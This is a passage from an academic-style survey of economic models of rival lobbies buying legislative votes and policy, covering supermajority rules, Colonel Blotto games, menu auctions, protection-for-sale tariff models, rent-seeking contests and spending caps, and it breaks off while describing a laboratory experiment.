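Legislators' preferences count for less than money because a leaning saves a lobbyist money only on the votes it would otherwise have to buy. If 101 legislators all lean towards one lobbyist by u, their combined leaning is 101u, but it reduces that lobbyist's bill for only the 51 votes needed for a majority. Preferences therefore count about half as much as budgets in a large legislature. Dekel and colleagues found that every legislator's preferences can matter when budgets are limited, and that extra budget strengthens a lobbyist more than an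 equal increase in legislators' support.

Winning a legislature can be expensive even without uncertainty. If each of the three members leans against the richer lobbyist by 5, it must pay two of them at least 5 each even if its rival offers nothing. In a mass election, voters who do not expect to affect the result would ignore such leanings and sell their votes for very little.

### Supermajority rules

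A supermajority rule favours the buyer who wants to block a measure, even when both sides can answer each other's offers. If a bill needs k of N votes from members with no views of their own, the opponent needs N − k + 1 votes to block it. With a budget of B, the opponent can offer each member of a blocking coalition B/(N − k + 1). The supporter must be able to pay that price to k members, so it needs about k/(N − k + 1) times the opponent's budget.

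| Rule, 101 members | Votes needed to pass | Supporter's required budget ratio when both can reply | Hurdle factor when the supporter moves first and cannot reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Two thirds | 68 | 2 | 2.97 |
| Three quarters | 76 | 2.92 | 3.88 |
| Nine tenths | 91 | 8.27 | 9.18 |
| Unanimity | 101 | 101 | 101 |

A supporter who can reply to the opponent's offers needs to outbid them only for the votes that the rule requires, while one who cannot reply has to protect all 101 members in advance, or pay more to protect fewer. Under the first four rules in the table, being able to reply saves the supporter slightly less than the opponent's whole budget. This cuts the cost of winning roughly in half under majority rule, but by a much smaller proportion when the rule requires nine tenths of the votes.

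Under unanimity the supporter saves nothing, because the opponent can use the same money repeatedly. The opponent offers its whole budget to one member, the supporter matches the offer, and the opponent moves on to the next member. By the end, the supporter has promised each of the 101 members as much as the opponent's full budget.

The same thing could happen in the neighbours' lawsuit. The charity could save the suit for 6 if the developer had no more offers to make. But if the developer can try each of the three neighbours in turn, the charity has to commit 6 to each and spends 18 in total. Being able to respond to an attack on a fragile coalition therefore helps much less than it first seems, unless each attempt uses up some of the attacker's money. The attacker would use up money by paying cash in advance to people who might still change their minds, but would lose nothing on a conditional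 offer that someone refuses.

### Supermajorities without a last mover

Baron (2006), in *Competitive Lobbying and Supermajorities in a Majority‐rule Institution*, found reasons why large coalitions may persist when both sides can reply to each other's offers, even though a buyer who can reply does not need to protect everyone in advance. In his model, legislators decide whether to consider a lobbyist's offer, whether to bring a proposal to a vote, and how to vote on it.

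A lobbyist may recruit more allies than it needs for the final vote to influence which proposals reach the floor, or to get to members before its rival does. Baron found some equilibria with bare majorities and others with supermajorities. A large paid coalition is therefore weak evidence that its buyer feared a last-minute counter-offer, because the buyer may have been trying to control the agenda.

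### Offers made at the same time

When neither buyer sees the other's offers until it is too late to respond, they are playing the Colonel Blotto game again, with each legislator as a separate contest and money in place of troops. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes a version in which both budgets are fixed and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. Dziubiński's *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) traces the game to Borel in 1921.

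In the standard game, players want to win as many contests (here, votes) as possible, and money has no other use. If money is finely divisible and the poorer side's budget is not tiny, the poorer side's expected share of the votes is half the ratio of its budget to the richer side's. With a budget of 80 against 100, it wins 40 per cent of the votes on average, and with 50 against 100, it wins 25 per cent.

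The poorer side does this by concentrating its money. With 101 members and budgets of 50 and 100, it offers nothing to about half the members, chosen at random, and offers each of the others a random amount between 0 and about 2. The richer side offers every member a random amount in the same range. The poorer side therefore competes on equal terms for about half the members and wins about half of those. *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009) calls this strategy "guerilla warfare". The strategy fails if the richer side can offer every member more than the poorer side's entire budget.

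Winning a quarter of the votes is useless when only a majority counts. In the same legislature, the hurdle factor is 1.98, and the richer buyer has slightly more than 1.98 times its rival's budget, so it can guarantee a majority by offering every member the same amount. A buyer seeking a majority therefore needs more than about half its rival's budget to have any chance.

Above that level, the poorer buyer can sometimes win. Suppose again that there are three legislators and budgets of 100 and 80. If the richer buyer divides its money equally, the poorer one can win by offering 40 to each of two members. Any other fixed division makes some pair of members even cheaper to buy, so the richer buyer has to divide its money unpredictably, and it still loses some of the time. If it could reply to the poorer buyer's offers, it could always win.

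Concentrating money on a few members is far more effective for a buyer who only needs to block. Suppose a measure requires all 101 votes, its supporter has a budget of 100, and an opponent with a budget of 10 offers all of it to one member chosen at random. The supporter can match that offer for at most ten members, so the opponent has at least a 90 per cent chance of reaching an unprotected member and blocking the measure.

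A buyer facing many separate decisions may also prefer to give up some of them. *Inside the West Wing* (Langtry 2024) models a government that uses jobs, committee seats and other favours to fight a different interest group over each law. Spending more improves a side's chances but does not guarantee a win. If the government cannot make deals and has a quarter of the resources it would need to be sure of winning everything, it spreads those resources across all the laws and has a one-half chance of winning each.

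A government that can make deals gives some groups what they want in exchange for contributions, which it uses to help win its fights with others. When the groups' demands are harmful enough, it concedes the least harmful ones until it can be certain of winning the remaining fights. A rival buyer can therefore help fund the contest with another rival. Langtry's example is the Obama administration's deal with the pharmaceutical industry over the Affordable Care Act. Leaked emails suggest that the industry was willing to spend $150 million on advertising for the reform in return for avoiding controls on drug prices.

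### Finding the cheapest bribe

All these results assume that buyers can work out their best offers, which is sometimes hard. Dziubiński solved many cases of the Blotto game with unequal budgets and indivisible units of money, but one range of budgets remains mostly unsolved for three or more contests. Even so, computer scientists have found practical ways to calculate good strategies numerically.

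Even with no rival, finding the cheapest bribe can be difficult. Barr, Aumann and Kraus (2025), in *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections*, studied a briber who wants a group of parties to win a given share of seats. In one of their examples, 35 voters support party X, 15 support its ally Y and 50 support Z. Parties with less than 20 per cent of the vote get no seats, so Y's votes are excluded and X has only 41 per cent of the rest. If an X voter costs 1 to bribe and a Z voter costs 2, the cheapest way to bring the alliance to half the seats is to pay five X voters, who already back the alliance, to support Y instead, so that Y reaches 20 per cent.

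Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition Tactics*, found that a computer can solve this kind of problem efficiently when each voter has a single price, even if parties need a minimum vote share to win seats. If the price depends on how far the bribe changes a voter's ranking of the parties, a minimum share makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case as the problem grows. In the 2025 work, which also covered elections where voters award points by rank, a minimum share made the problem NP-hard even when every voter cost the same.

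These results offer little protection against a capable buyer. They show the difficulty of finding an exact answer in the worst case, but a real buyer may be content to overpay slightly. The difficulty also depends on having many parties, since a computer can check every possible division of the vote when there are only a few. A buyer in a real parliament would probably find it harder to learn what each person would accept than to do the calculation.

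## Theory: several lobbies bidding for one government's policy

So far the buyers have competed for votes on a single measure, but a government often has more than two options. A lobby that cannot get the policy it wants may pay for a weaker version. In a *menu auction*, each lobby offers one government a payment for each possible policy. The government chooses the policy that leaves it best off, and each lobby pays what it offered for that policy. In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) developed the theory for lobbies that know one another's stakes and make their offers at the same time. This theory is part of the study of *common agency*, in which several parties try to influence the same decision-maker.

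### What the winner has to pay

Suppose policy A is worth 10 to lobby 1 and −2 to the government, perhaps because of lost popularity. Policy B is worth 7 to lobby 2 and 0 to the government. Neither lobby cares about the other's policy, and the government can also choose neither policy.

If lobby 1 is alone, it pays 2 for policy A, which just covers the government's cost, and keeps a gain of 8. If lobby 2 then appears, it can offer up to 7 for policy B. Lobby 1 must now pay 9 to keep policy A, which covers the government's cost of 2 and matches lobby 2's offer of 7. Policy A still wins, so lobby 2 pays nothing, but its presence cuts lobby 1's gain from 8 to 1 and gives the government a gain of 7.

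Lobby 1's payment of 9 equals the harm its presence does to lobby 2 and the government. Without lobby 1, the government would choose policy B, and lobby 2 and the government would share a gain of 7. With lobby 1, they get policy A, which leaves them with a loss of 2 before any payment. Bernheim and Whinston compare this to the Groves–Clarke mechanism, a procedure for public decisions that charges each participant for the loss it causes the others by taking part. When there are two bidders and the decision-maker has no preferences of its own, each bidder gains the same amount under both systems.

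Lobby 1's payment does not depend on its own stake, so it would still pay 9 if policy A were worth 20 to it. Lobby 2's stake matters more. If policy B were worth 9 to lobby 2, B would win and lobby 2 would pay 8, because 8 is the most that lobby 1 could leave the government with.

As in the contests for votes, a limited budget can change the winner. If lobby 1 can raise only 8, lobby 2 wins by spending slightly more than 6. Lobby 2 can also win if it is better at pleasing the government. If every 1 it spends on favours is worth 1.5 to officials, its 7 counts as 10.5, and it wins by spending about 5.3.

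### Truthful schedules

A lobby's schedule of offers is *truthful* if the offers differ by exactly as much as the policies differ in value to the lobby, except that no offer falls below zero. The lobby decides how much it wants to gain and, for each policy, offers any value above that amount. In the case above, lobby 1 aims to gain 1, so it offers 9 for policy A and nothing for policy B.

When all lobbies make truthful offers, the government's choice maximises the *joint payoff*, which is the total value of a policy to the lobbies minus its cost to the government. If another policy would raise the joint payoff by 3, the offers for it would leave the government at least 3 better off, so the government would switch.

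Suppose there is also a compromise, policy C, which is worth 6 to lobby 1 and 5 to lobby 2 and costs the government nothing.

| Policy | Value to lobby 1 | Value to lobby 2 | Cost to government | Joint payoff | Lobby 1's offer | Lobby 2's offer | Government's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

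The compromise has the highest joint payoff, so the government chooses it. Each lobby pays 2, which is again the harm its presence does to the others. The government now gains only 4, compared with 7 when it chose between A and B. Bernheim and Whinston found that the decision-maker's payoff rises with conflict between the bidders. A government that wants the money therefore has a reason to keep compromises off the agenda.

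Lobbies do not have to make truthful offers, and equilibria in which they don't can be wasteful. In one of Bernheim and Whinston's examples, two bidders compete for an object in two parts. The first bidder values the parts at 6 and 5 separately and 8 together, while the second values them at 5 and 6 separately and 7 together. Giving each bidder the part it values more creates a total value of 12. But if both offer 7 for the whole object and nothing for either part, neither can do better by changing its own offers. The first bidder then gets both parts, for a total value of only 8. The seller has no reason to prevent this, because it receives 7 rather than the 3 it would get from truthful offers.

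Bernheim and Whinston give two reasons to expect truthful offers. The first is that a lobby always has a truthful schedule among its best replies, whatever the other lobbies offer. This is fairly weak support, since the lobby may have other best replies too. The second is that truthful outcomes are stable when lobbies can talk but cannot make binding agreements. No group of lobbies can find a change that benefits all its members and that they would then stick to. Only the payoffs from truthful schedules are stable in this way. Ko showed in *Menu auctions with non-transferable utilities and budget constraints* that the result still holds when bidders have limited budgets.

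### Allies and collusion

When several lobbies want similar things, the theory may not determine how they split the payment. Bernheim and Whinston describe three lobbies and three policies. The first policy is worth 10 to each lobby. The second is worth 16 to the first lobby, 13 to the second and nothing to the third. The third is worth 13 to the third lobby and nothing to the others. The first policy wins because it has the highest joint payoff, 30. The third lobby pays 9, because the other two would have gained 29 without it and now gain 20. The first two lobbies must pay 3 between them to stop the third from getting its favourite policy. The first policy would still win if either of them dropped out, so each would like the other to pay.

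Opposing lobbies can save much more by colluding. In the original case, lobby 1 could pay lobby 2 to withdraw, then pay the government 2 instead of 9, and the two lobbies could share the 7 saved. Bernheim and Whinston's stability test does not rule this out, because it leaves out side payments and binding agreements. But lobby 2 could take the money and bid anyway, so the deal needs to be enforced, for example by a joint association or the prospect of future dealings.

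Rivals who share an agent can sometimes achieve the results of cooperation without an explicit agreement. Bernheim and Whinston consider rival manufacturers who hire the same marketing agent and pay it a commission equal to price minus production cost. The agent then chooses the marketing that maximises the manufacturers' combined profits. Competition between agents returns the commissions to the manufacturers in other forms. A government usually has no competitor, so lobbies cannot expect to get their money back that way.

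Bombardini and Trebbi found in *Competition and Political Organization* that American industries with many firms selling similar products tend to lobby together through trade associations. Firms in concentrated industries with more distinctive products lobby individually more often. The finding concerns cooperation between firms that mostly want the same policy, so we can infer little from it about how often opponents buy each other off.

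### Tariffs for sale

*Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992) applied the menu auction to trade policy, and its 1994 journal version became the standard model of lobbying for tariffs. In the model, each industry uses labour and an input useful only in that industry, such as specialised machinery. A tariff raises the domestic price of the industry's product, which benefits the owners of the input and harms consumers. In some industries, the owners have formed a lobby. Each lobby's offers depend on every industry's tariff, because its members also buy other industries' products.

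The government maximises C + aW, where C is total contributions and W is the welfare of the whole population. The weight a is the number of dollars in contributions that the government wants in return for each dollar of lost welfare. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, restate the resulting formula for protection, which can be written as

t/(1 + t) = [(I − α)/(a + α)] × (z/e)

Here t is the tariff as a share of the world price, I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it does not, and α is the share of the population that belongs to a lobby. The variable z is domestic output divided by imports, and e measures how sharply imports fall as their price rises.

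An organised industry gets a higher tariff when z, the ratio of domestic output to imports, is large, because its owners gain on everything they produce while the public's loss depends on the volume of imports. It gets a lower tariff when e, the elasticity of import demand, is large, because the tariff then does more economic damage.

Suppose z/e is 1, lobbies represent a tenth of the population and a is 9. An organised industry then gets a tariff of about 11 per cent. An unorganised industry does worse than under free trade, because the government subsidises competing imports by about 1 per cent. It does this because lobby members buy those goods and want lower prices.

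People without a lobby affect policy only through the weight the government puts on welfare. Suppose policy A also costs the unorganised public 20, and the government's cost of 2 fully reflects its concern for them. Policy A still wins, even though the total loss exceeds everything lobby 1 gains. Competition from lobby 2 raises the price lobby 1 pays for A without helping the public. It would help only if lobby 2 wanted a less harmful policy and could outbid lobby 1.

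### Who keeps the gains

If every industry has a lobby and everyone belongs to one, I and α are both 1 and the formula gives free trade. The lobbies may still pay a lot for it.

Suppose two lobbies each represent half the population. A tariff for one half gives it 5 and costs the other half 6. The government values welfare and contributions equally, so it counts either tariff as a loss of 1. Without lobbying it would choose free trade. With truthful offers it still chooses free trade, but each lobby pays 4. Lobby 1 has to pay 4 to prevent a tariff for lobby 2 because, if it offered nothing, lobby 2 and the government could gain 4 between them from that tariff.

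The government collects 8 for a policy it would have chosen anyway. Both halves of the population would be better off if nobody could lobby, but if only one half gave up its lobby, that half would lose 6 instead of 4.

The opposite happens when the lobbies' interests do not conflict. If each lobby represents a few owners who buy very little from the other industries, none will pay to stop another's tariff. Each then has to compensate the government only for the public's loss, and it keeps the rest of its gain.

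Grossman and Helpman also argue that lobbies may prefer tariffs to more efficient ways of transferring income. One likely reason follows from Bernheim and Whinston's result that when lobbies compete over the division of a fixed sum, the decision-maker extracts all of it. If two lobbies compete for a cash grant of 10, each is willing to pay up to 10 for it, so the government collects the full 10. Tariffs waste some of the money but may leave the lobbies with more than a cash grant would.

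### How much weight governments put on welfare

Goldberg and Maggi tested the formula on American non-tariff barriers from 1983. They divided a total weight of 1 between welfare and contributions, and estimated the weight on welfare at about 0.98, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.97 to 0.99. The estimate implies that *a* is about 49. With that value, the organised industry's tariff in the example above would fall from 11 per cent to just under 2 per cent.

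Taken literally, the estimate means that an industry had to contribute about $49 for every dollar of harm that protecting it did to the public. Yet the data were inconsistent with the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare, and the pattern of protection broadly fitted the model.

Competition between lobbies could explain why governments seem to place so much weight on public welfare. Steelmakers want a tariff on steel and carmakers do not, so their offers may cancel out. An observer who sees free trade could then mistake a government that sells policy cheaply for one devoted to the public. Gawande and Krishna (2005), in *Lobbying Competition Over US Trade Policy*, tested this by including industries that buy one another's products. Protection was lower where the buyers had organised, as the theory predicts. But the estimated weight on welfare fell only from about 240–700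 to about 125–500, depending on how much an industry had to spend to count as organised, so rivalry explained little of the high weight in the American data. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2005), in *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy*, later found that rivalry changed the estimates substantially in a sample of more than 40 countries.

Another explanation is that most researchers used data too coarse for the question. Governments set tariffs product by product, while output figures usually cover whole industries. Two industries can have the same average tariff even if the government closely followed the formula for every product, which makes lobbying look unimportant. Solleder, Silvy and Olarreaga (2026), in *Protection for sale without aggregation bias*, estimated output for individual products in 142 countries and found that the average weight on welfare fell by 77 per cent.

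In slides from 2023, Solleder and colleagues reported an average welfare share of 0.76 with broad product groups and 0.25 with the finest ones. At 0.25, a dollar of contributions counts three times as much as a dollar of welfare. These figures depend on strong assumptions. The researchers used a statistical model to predict much of the output data, and they inferred which products had lobbies partly from unexpectedly high tariffs. When they treated every product as organised, the share still fell from 0.94 to 0.52.

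The slides also cite a rough calculation from Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's *Is Protection for Sale?* (2000), based on lobbying for the American sugar quota of 1983. It gives a welfare share of only 0.0018, as if $1 in contributions had bought a policy that cost the public more than $500. Estimates this far apart are hard to treat as measurements of the same government's price.

Comparisons between countries look more plausible. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, estimated *a* for 54 countries and found values from 0.06 in Nepal to more than 50 in Hong Kong and Singapore. Their ranking correlated at 0.67 with Transparency International's index of perceived corruption. However, they assumed that every industry had a lobby, so a country with low tariffs for any reason appears to have a public-spirited government. Goldberg and Maggi had avoided a related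 problem by not using tariffs, which governments negotiate with one another.

The formula's good fit may also be weak evidence that lobbies bid for protection. In *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) simulated a simpler model in which organised industries receive protection whenever imports surge. The standard tests produced estimates consistent with Grossman and Helpman's model, even though no industry in the simulation bid for tariffs.

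Lobbying probably affects who gets protection. The Becker Friedman Institute summarises research on American tariffs in 2017 in which redistribution appeared to explain about 30 per cent of the variation, and the industries that lobbied most were clear winners. But the estimates of *a* provide little evidence on whether rivals bid up the price of a policy. Goldberg and Maggi replaced the menu auction with a bargaining model and obtained the same tariffs, and they point out that neither version gives a simple prediction about contributions.

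### Promises that a government can believe

A menu auction also requires everyone to keep their promises. Lobby 1 owes the government 9 once policy A is in place, but no court would enforce a bribe. Bernheim and Whinston mention regulators who take well-paid jobs in the industry after leaving government. An official who expects such a job has to trust the industry for years to keep its promise.

The losing lobby's promise has to be believable too, even though that lobby never pays. If the government thinks lobby 2 would actually pay no more than 3.5 for policy B, lobby 1 can win with 5.5 instead of 9. A rival with plenty of money but a poor reputation may therefore do little to raise the price.

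Song (2008), in *Protection for Sale*, objects that real lobbies do not offer a payment for every possible tariff or control which policies a government considers. Song also criticises the model for ignoring the legislature, which in the United States had to ratify trade policy that the executive initiated.

### One government or many legislators

A voting body cannot be expected to maximise the joint payoff, because a majority can ignore the minority's losses, whereas a single decision-maker counts every cost to itself. The developer could win by paying two of the three neighbours a total of 20, but a sole owner facing the full loss of 30 would have refused the developer's maximum offer of 25.

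Gawande, Pinto and Pinto (2025), in *Heterogeneous Districts, Interests, and Trade Policy*, derive national tariffs from the preferences of individual congressional districts, with exporters as a counterweight to industries that want protection. In Serlin and You's (2026) *Protection by Covariance*, lobbies give friendly legislators information and labour, which increases those legislators' influence over policy. Serlin and You argue that if lobbies were buying policy instead, they would concentrate on legislators who opposed them, but studies repeatedly find that lobbies approach their allies.

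A legislator who gains influence this way can also use it for other industries in the same district. Serlin and You measured how far each American industry shared its locations with large industries that had much to gain from lobbying. Between 1989 and 2016, an increase of two standard deviations in this measure was associated with tariffs higher by 17 or 24 per cent of the average, depending on how they measured tariffs. Industries that do not lobby can therefore benefit from neighbours that do, so comparing the two groups makes lobbying look less effective than it is. Serlin and You offer this as another reason for the high estimates of a.

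If lobbying mostly works by strengthening allies, a second lobby can support legislators on the other side instead of outbidding the first for the same person's favour. No official then collects the difference between two bids, and the losing lobby has still spent its money on its allies.

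## Theory: lobbying contests in which losers also pay

Lobbies that back opposing legislators have usually spent their money before anyone knows who has won, and the loser does not get it back. Economists model this kind of rivalry as a *contest*, in which each side chooses how much to spend, spending more improves its chances, and everyone pays whatever the result. The money may go to the people whose support decides the matter, or to advertising, lawyers or staff time.

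Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, trace the idea to a 1967 article by the economist Gordon Tullock on tariffs, monopoly and theft. Thieves who compete to rob the same house all spend time planning. That time is lost, even though the robbery only transfers money. Rivals for a government privilege use up effort in the same way. *Rent dissipation* is the share of a prize's value that rivals use up competing for it.

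Corchón shows in *The theory of contests* how much competing for a monopoly could add to the loss it causes when the demand curve is a straight line. High prices alone destroy a quarter of the value that the market could produce, and the monopolist's profit is another half. If rivals use up resources equal to the whole profit in competing for the monopoly, the loss rises to three quarters.

### Tullock's lottery contest

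In the simplest version of Tullock's model, a side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as if each dollar bought a lottery ticket. Suppose n rivals each value the prize at V. A rival that spends e, when everyone together spends E, wins with probability e/E. An extra dollar raises that probability by (E − e)/E², and the rival keeps spending until the improvement is worth exactly a dollar:

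V(E − e)/E² = 1

Equal rivals spend equal amounts, so e is E/n. Substituting this gives

E = V(n − 1)/n

If the prize is worth 100, two rivals spend 25 each, for a total of 50. Three rivals spend about 67 in total, and ten spend 90. Each rival spends less as more join, but the total approaches the full value of the prize.

Each rival can expect to gain V/n², which is 25 with two rivals and 1 with ten. If anyone can enter and people could earn 1 elsewhere, the contest therefore attracts ten rivals.

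When two rivals value the prize differently, at V₁ and V₂, the same condition applies to each of them. It can be rearranged as e = E − E²/V for each side, and adding the two equations gives

E = V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂)

Each side spends in proportion to the value it places on the prize. If those values are 1,000 and 100, the stronger side spends about 83 and the weaker side about 8, for a total of about 91. The weaker side wins one time in eleven. A third rival would join only if it valued the prize at more than the 91 that the other two already spend.

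### When the highest spender always wins

Luck plays a large part in the lottery contest. In an all-pay auction, the side that spends more always wins. The sides choose their spending at the same time, and both have to be unpredictable, because if one side always spent 60, the other could win with 61.

If two rivals both value the prize at 100, each spends a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Each spends 50 on average, so their total spending averages 100 and neither gains anything on average. Adding more rivals who also value the prize at 100 leaves the average total unchanged.

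Now suppose the two sides value the prize at 1,000 and 100. The weaker side will never spend more than 100, so the stronger side doesn't need to either. The stronger side spends a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. If the weaker side spends x, it wins the prize of 100 with probability x/100, so on average it only gets its x back. It is therefore willing to stay out, and does so 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it also spends a random amount between 0 and 100. When the stronger side spends x, it then wins with probability 0.9 + x/1,000, so its expected net gain is 900 for any x in that range.

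The stronger side spends 50 on average and the weaker side 5, for a total of 55. In general, if V₁ is the larger value, average total spending is

V₂/2 + V₂²/(2V₁) = V₂(V₁ + V₂)/(2V₁)

| Values of the two sides | Total, lottery contest | Weaker side's chance, lottery contest | Average total, all-pay auction | Weaker side's chance, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 | 50% | 100 | 50% |
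| 200 and 100 | 67 | 33% | 75 | 25% |
| 1,000 and 100 | 91 | 9% | 55 | 5% |
| 10,000 and 100 | 99 | 1% | 50.5 | 0.5% |

### How a strong rival discourages spending

In the all-pay auction, making one side stronger reduces total spending. If the value it places on winning rises from 100 to 1,000 while its rival's stays at 100, it still spends 50 on average, because the rival will never spend more than 100. The rival's average falls from 50 to 5, because it now expects to lose. Economists call this the *discouragement effect*.

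The weaker side is discouraged in the lottery contest too, and its spending falls from 25 to 8. But in this contest the stronger side raises its spending by more than the weaker side cuts, because each extra dollar still improves its odds. The lottery contest produces more total spending than the all-pay auction when the stronger side values winning more than about 2.4 times as much as the weaker side does.

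A side can be strong because it has plenty of money, even if it cares no more about the result than its rival. In Corchón's version of the lottery contest, only the ratio of the value a side places on winning to its cost of effort matters. A buyer that finds it a tenth as hard as its rival to give up a dollar will behave as if the prize were worth ten times as much to it.

Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used unequal stakes to explain why few groups compete for political favours, and why those groups spend little compared with what the favours are worth. Subjects in laboratory contests often spend more than such models predict, so real rivals may also spend more.

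A group's combined stake can also overstate how hard it will lobby. Suppose 1,000 residents would each gain 1 from stopping a project that is worth 100 to a firm. Together they have ten times as much at stake, but each would prefer that the others contribute. Hillman and Long note that if each extra dollar of effort is equally burdensome to a contributor, only the member with the most to gain contributes anything. The residents then behave like a single rival with a value of 1, and total spending in the lottery contest is slightly below 1. Groups do better if they can punish members who don't contribute, or if effort becomes more burdensome the more one person supplies, as with volunteers' evenings, because members then have a reason to share the work.

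Discouragement is stronger when one side can commit its money first. If the stronger side has visibly committed 100 to a lottery contest, a rival with a value of 100 would lose on average by spending anything. The stronger side therefore wins for certain and gains 900, compared with about 826 when both sides choose at once. Langtry finds that a government that moves before the lobbies can likewise deter all of them if it has enough political capital.

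Hiding how much each side values winning matters less when the sides choose at the same time than when they take turns. In Dekel and colleagues' example of turn-taking, with values equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, hiding them raised average spending from almost nothing to 33. When the sides choose at the same time, average spending is also 33 if the values are hidden, but it is still about 28 if both sides know both values.

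### Excluding the strongest bidder

The main result of *Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) is that a politician who collects the money in an all-pay auction may gain by excluding the bidder who values the prize most. Suppose three lobbies value a contract at 1,000, 100 and 90. If all three compete, the one that values it at 90 spends nothing and the politician collects 55 on average. If the politician excludes the strongest lobby, the other two are closely matched and together spend about 86 on average.

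A politician could raise more in an ordinary auction, where the losers keep their money. But Baye and colleagues point out that returning the losers' contributions would make it obvious that the favour was for sale.

Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, object that the result depends on giving the prize to whoever spends most. The politician could instead require the strongest lobby to outspend the others by a set margin. With values of 1,000 and 100, that margin can be almost 900. The strongest lobby adds the margin to what it would otherwise have spent, and its chance of winning stays at 95 per cent. The politician collects about 955. Under this rule, the politician never collects more by excluding the strongest lobby.

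The handicap works only if lobbies believe that the politician would give the prize to someone who paid far less. Gale and Stegeman assume that the politician does not care who wins, which makes the threat believable. Exclusion requires less of the politician, who only has to keep one lobby off the shortlist.

Whether excluding the strongest lobby raises total spending also depends on how strongly spending determines the winner. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that it does not in the lottery contest. With the same three lobbies, exclusion would cut total spending from about 91 to 47.

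### Spending caps

A cap on what each side may spend can also increase total spending, as Che and Gale (1998) found in *Caps on Political Lobbying*. In an all-pay auction where one side values winning at 1,000 and the other at 100, the two spend a combined 55 on average without a cap. If neither may spend more than 45, the stronger side can no longer outspend a rival that spends the maximum, so the weaker side has more reason to compete. Both spend 45, for a total of 90, and each wins half the time.

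Any cap between 27.5 and 50 raises average spending in this case. A cap between 50 and 100 has no effect on the average, and one below 27.5 reduces it.

The cap also raises the weaker side's chance of winning from 5 per cent to 50 per cent. This is a loss for society if the value each side places on the prize reflects its social worth. Che and Gale add that it could be a gain if the weaker side represents a scattered group such as consumers, whose spending understates how much they have at stake.

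They note that real spending on campaigns for the US Congress doubled between 1976 and 1992, after Congress had limited contributions. They don't treat this as proof, since other things changed too and donors had ways around the limits.

Kaplan and Wettstein, in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, showed that such loopholes can remove the effect. They cite the Israeli party that won the 1999 election and was then fined $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance laws. If both sides can exceed a cap at the same extra cost, they contribute less than they would without it but bear the same total cost, including fines and less efficient ways of spending. Their chances of winning do not change. The recipients of the contributions are worse off.

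In a reply also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale (2006) argued that a leaky cap can still raise total costs if it hurts the stronger side more. This could happen if the stronger side is better at raising money while its rival relies on volunteers. More generally, whatever narrows the gap between the sides in an all-pay auction makes them compete harder.

Caps do not have this perverse effect in the lottery contest, according to Fang. With values of 1,000 and 100 and a cap of 45, the stronger side spends 45 and the weaker side raises its spending from 8 to 22. Total spending falls from 91 to 67.

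### Payments to the group and money that is wasted

These totals don't show who receives the money. Suppose two equal buyers compete in a lottery contest for a committee's decision, and each values winning at 100. Together they spend 50. The committee members gain all of it if the buyers spend it on gifts to them, but nothing if the buyers spend it on advertising and lawyers, and the people hired could have done other work. Che and Gale allow for cases in between by assuming that a fixed fraction of each dollar is wasted. If half is wasted, a cap that raises spending from 55 to 90 raises both the recipients' gain and the waste from 27.5 to 45.

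Persuasion is not always pure waste, because research or opinion surveys might give legislators useful information about how a bill would affect their constituents.

Wasteful rivalry can also protect the members by making a harmful decision less likely. Suppose one buyer wants a decision that would cost the committee 30. Without a rival, it could win a lottery contest with a token effort, and the members would lose the full 30. An equal rival on the other side cuts their expected loss to 15, even if none of the buyers' spending reaches them. If the buyers' 50 does reach the members, their expected net gain is 35.

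The lottery contest probably describes persuasion better than the all-pay auction. Langtry cites work by Skaperdas and Vaidya that derives the lottery rule from rivals presenting evidence to an audience. An official who compares contributions is closer to running an all-pay auction. If so, lopsided rivalry is bad for officials in both cases. In a contest of persuasion, the rich side keeps spending, but little of the money reaches officials. In a contest of contributions, officials receive the money, but the rich side discourages its rival from offering much.

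Buyers may prefer to avoid the contest. Two rivals who each value the prize at 100 expect to gain 25 each from a lottery contest, but 50 each from tossing a coin for it. If one values the prize at 1,000 and the other at 100, the first would refuse the coin toss, because it expects to gain 826 from the contest and only 500 from the toss.

*Rent dissipation and efficiency in a contest with asymmetric valuations* proposes judging a contest by how much the winner values the prize as well as by how much spending is wasted. If two sides value the prize at 1,000 and 100, a coin toss wastes nothing and produces an average value of 550. A lottery contest produces about 827, even after subtracting all the spending as waste, because the side that values the prize more usually wins.

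Payments that reach the members can still lead to waste earlier, when people compete for the seats. Hillman and Long describe bureaucracies where officials pay their superiors for promotion because the higher post brings in more bribes, and universities where bribes from students make academic posts worth competing for. If a committee seat will bring its holder 50 from rival buyers, two equal candidates would spend 25 in total to win it, and ten would spend 45. Rivalry between buyers therefore enriches current members, but later candidates may together spend most of the gain competing for the seats.

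## Laboratory experiments with rival buyers

Whether people bid as these models predict is easiest to check in a laboratory, where researchers can see every offer, including those that fail.

### Students as lobbies

Fehrler and Schneider tested Groseclose and Snyder's model with students from two universities in Zurich. In each round, one student played the supporter of a bill and another played its opponent. A computer played the legislators and followed the model's rules for voting and payment.

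Most of the sessions used a legislature of seven. Winning was worth 300 points (6 Swiss francs) to the supporter and 12, 60 or 180 points to the opponent. The students changed partners after every round. The text of the 2019 working paper gives 162 participants, which is the number in the seven-member sessions alone. Its table of sessions adds up to 274, which is probably the full total.

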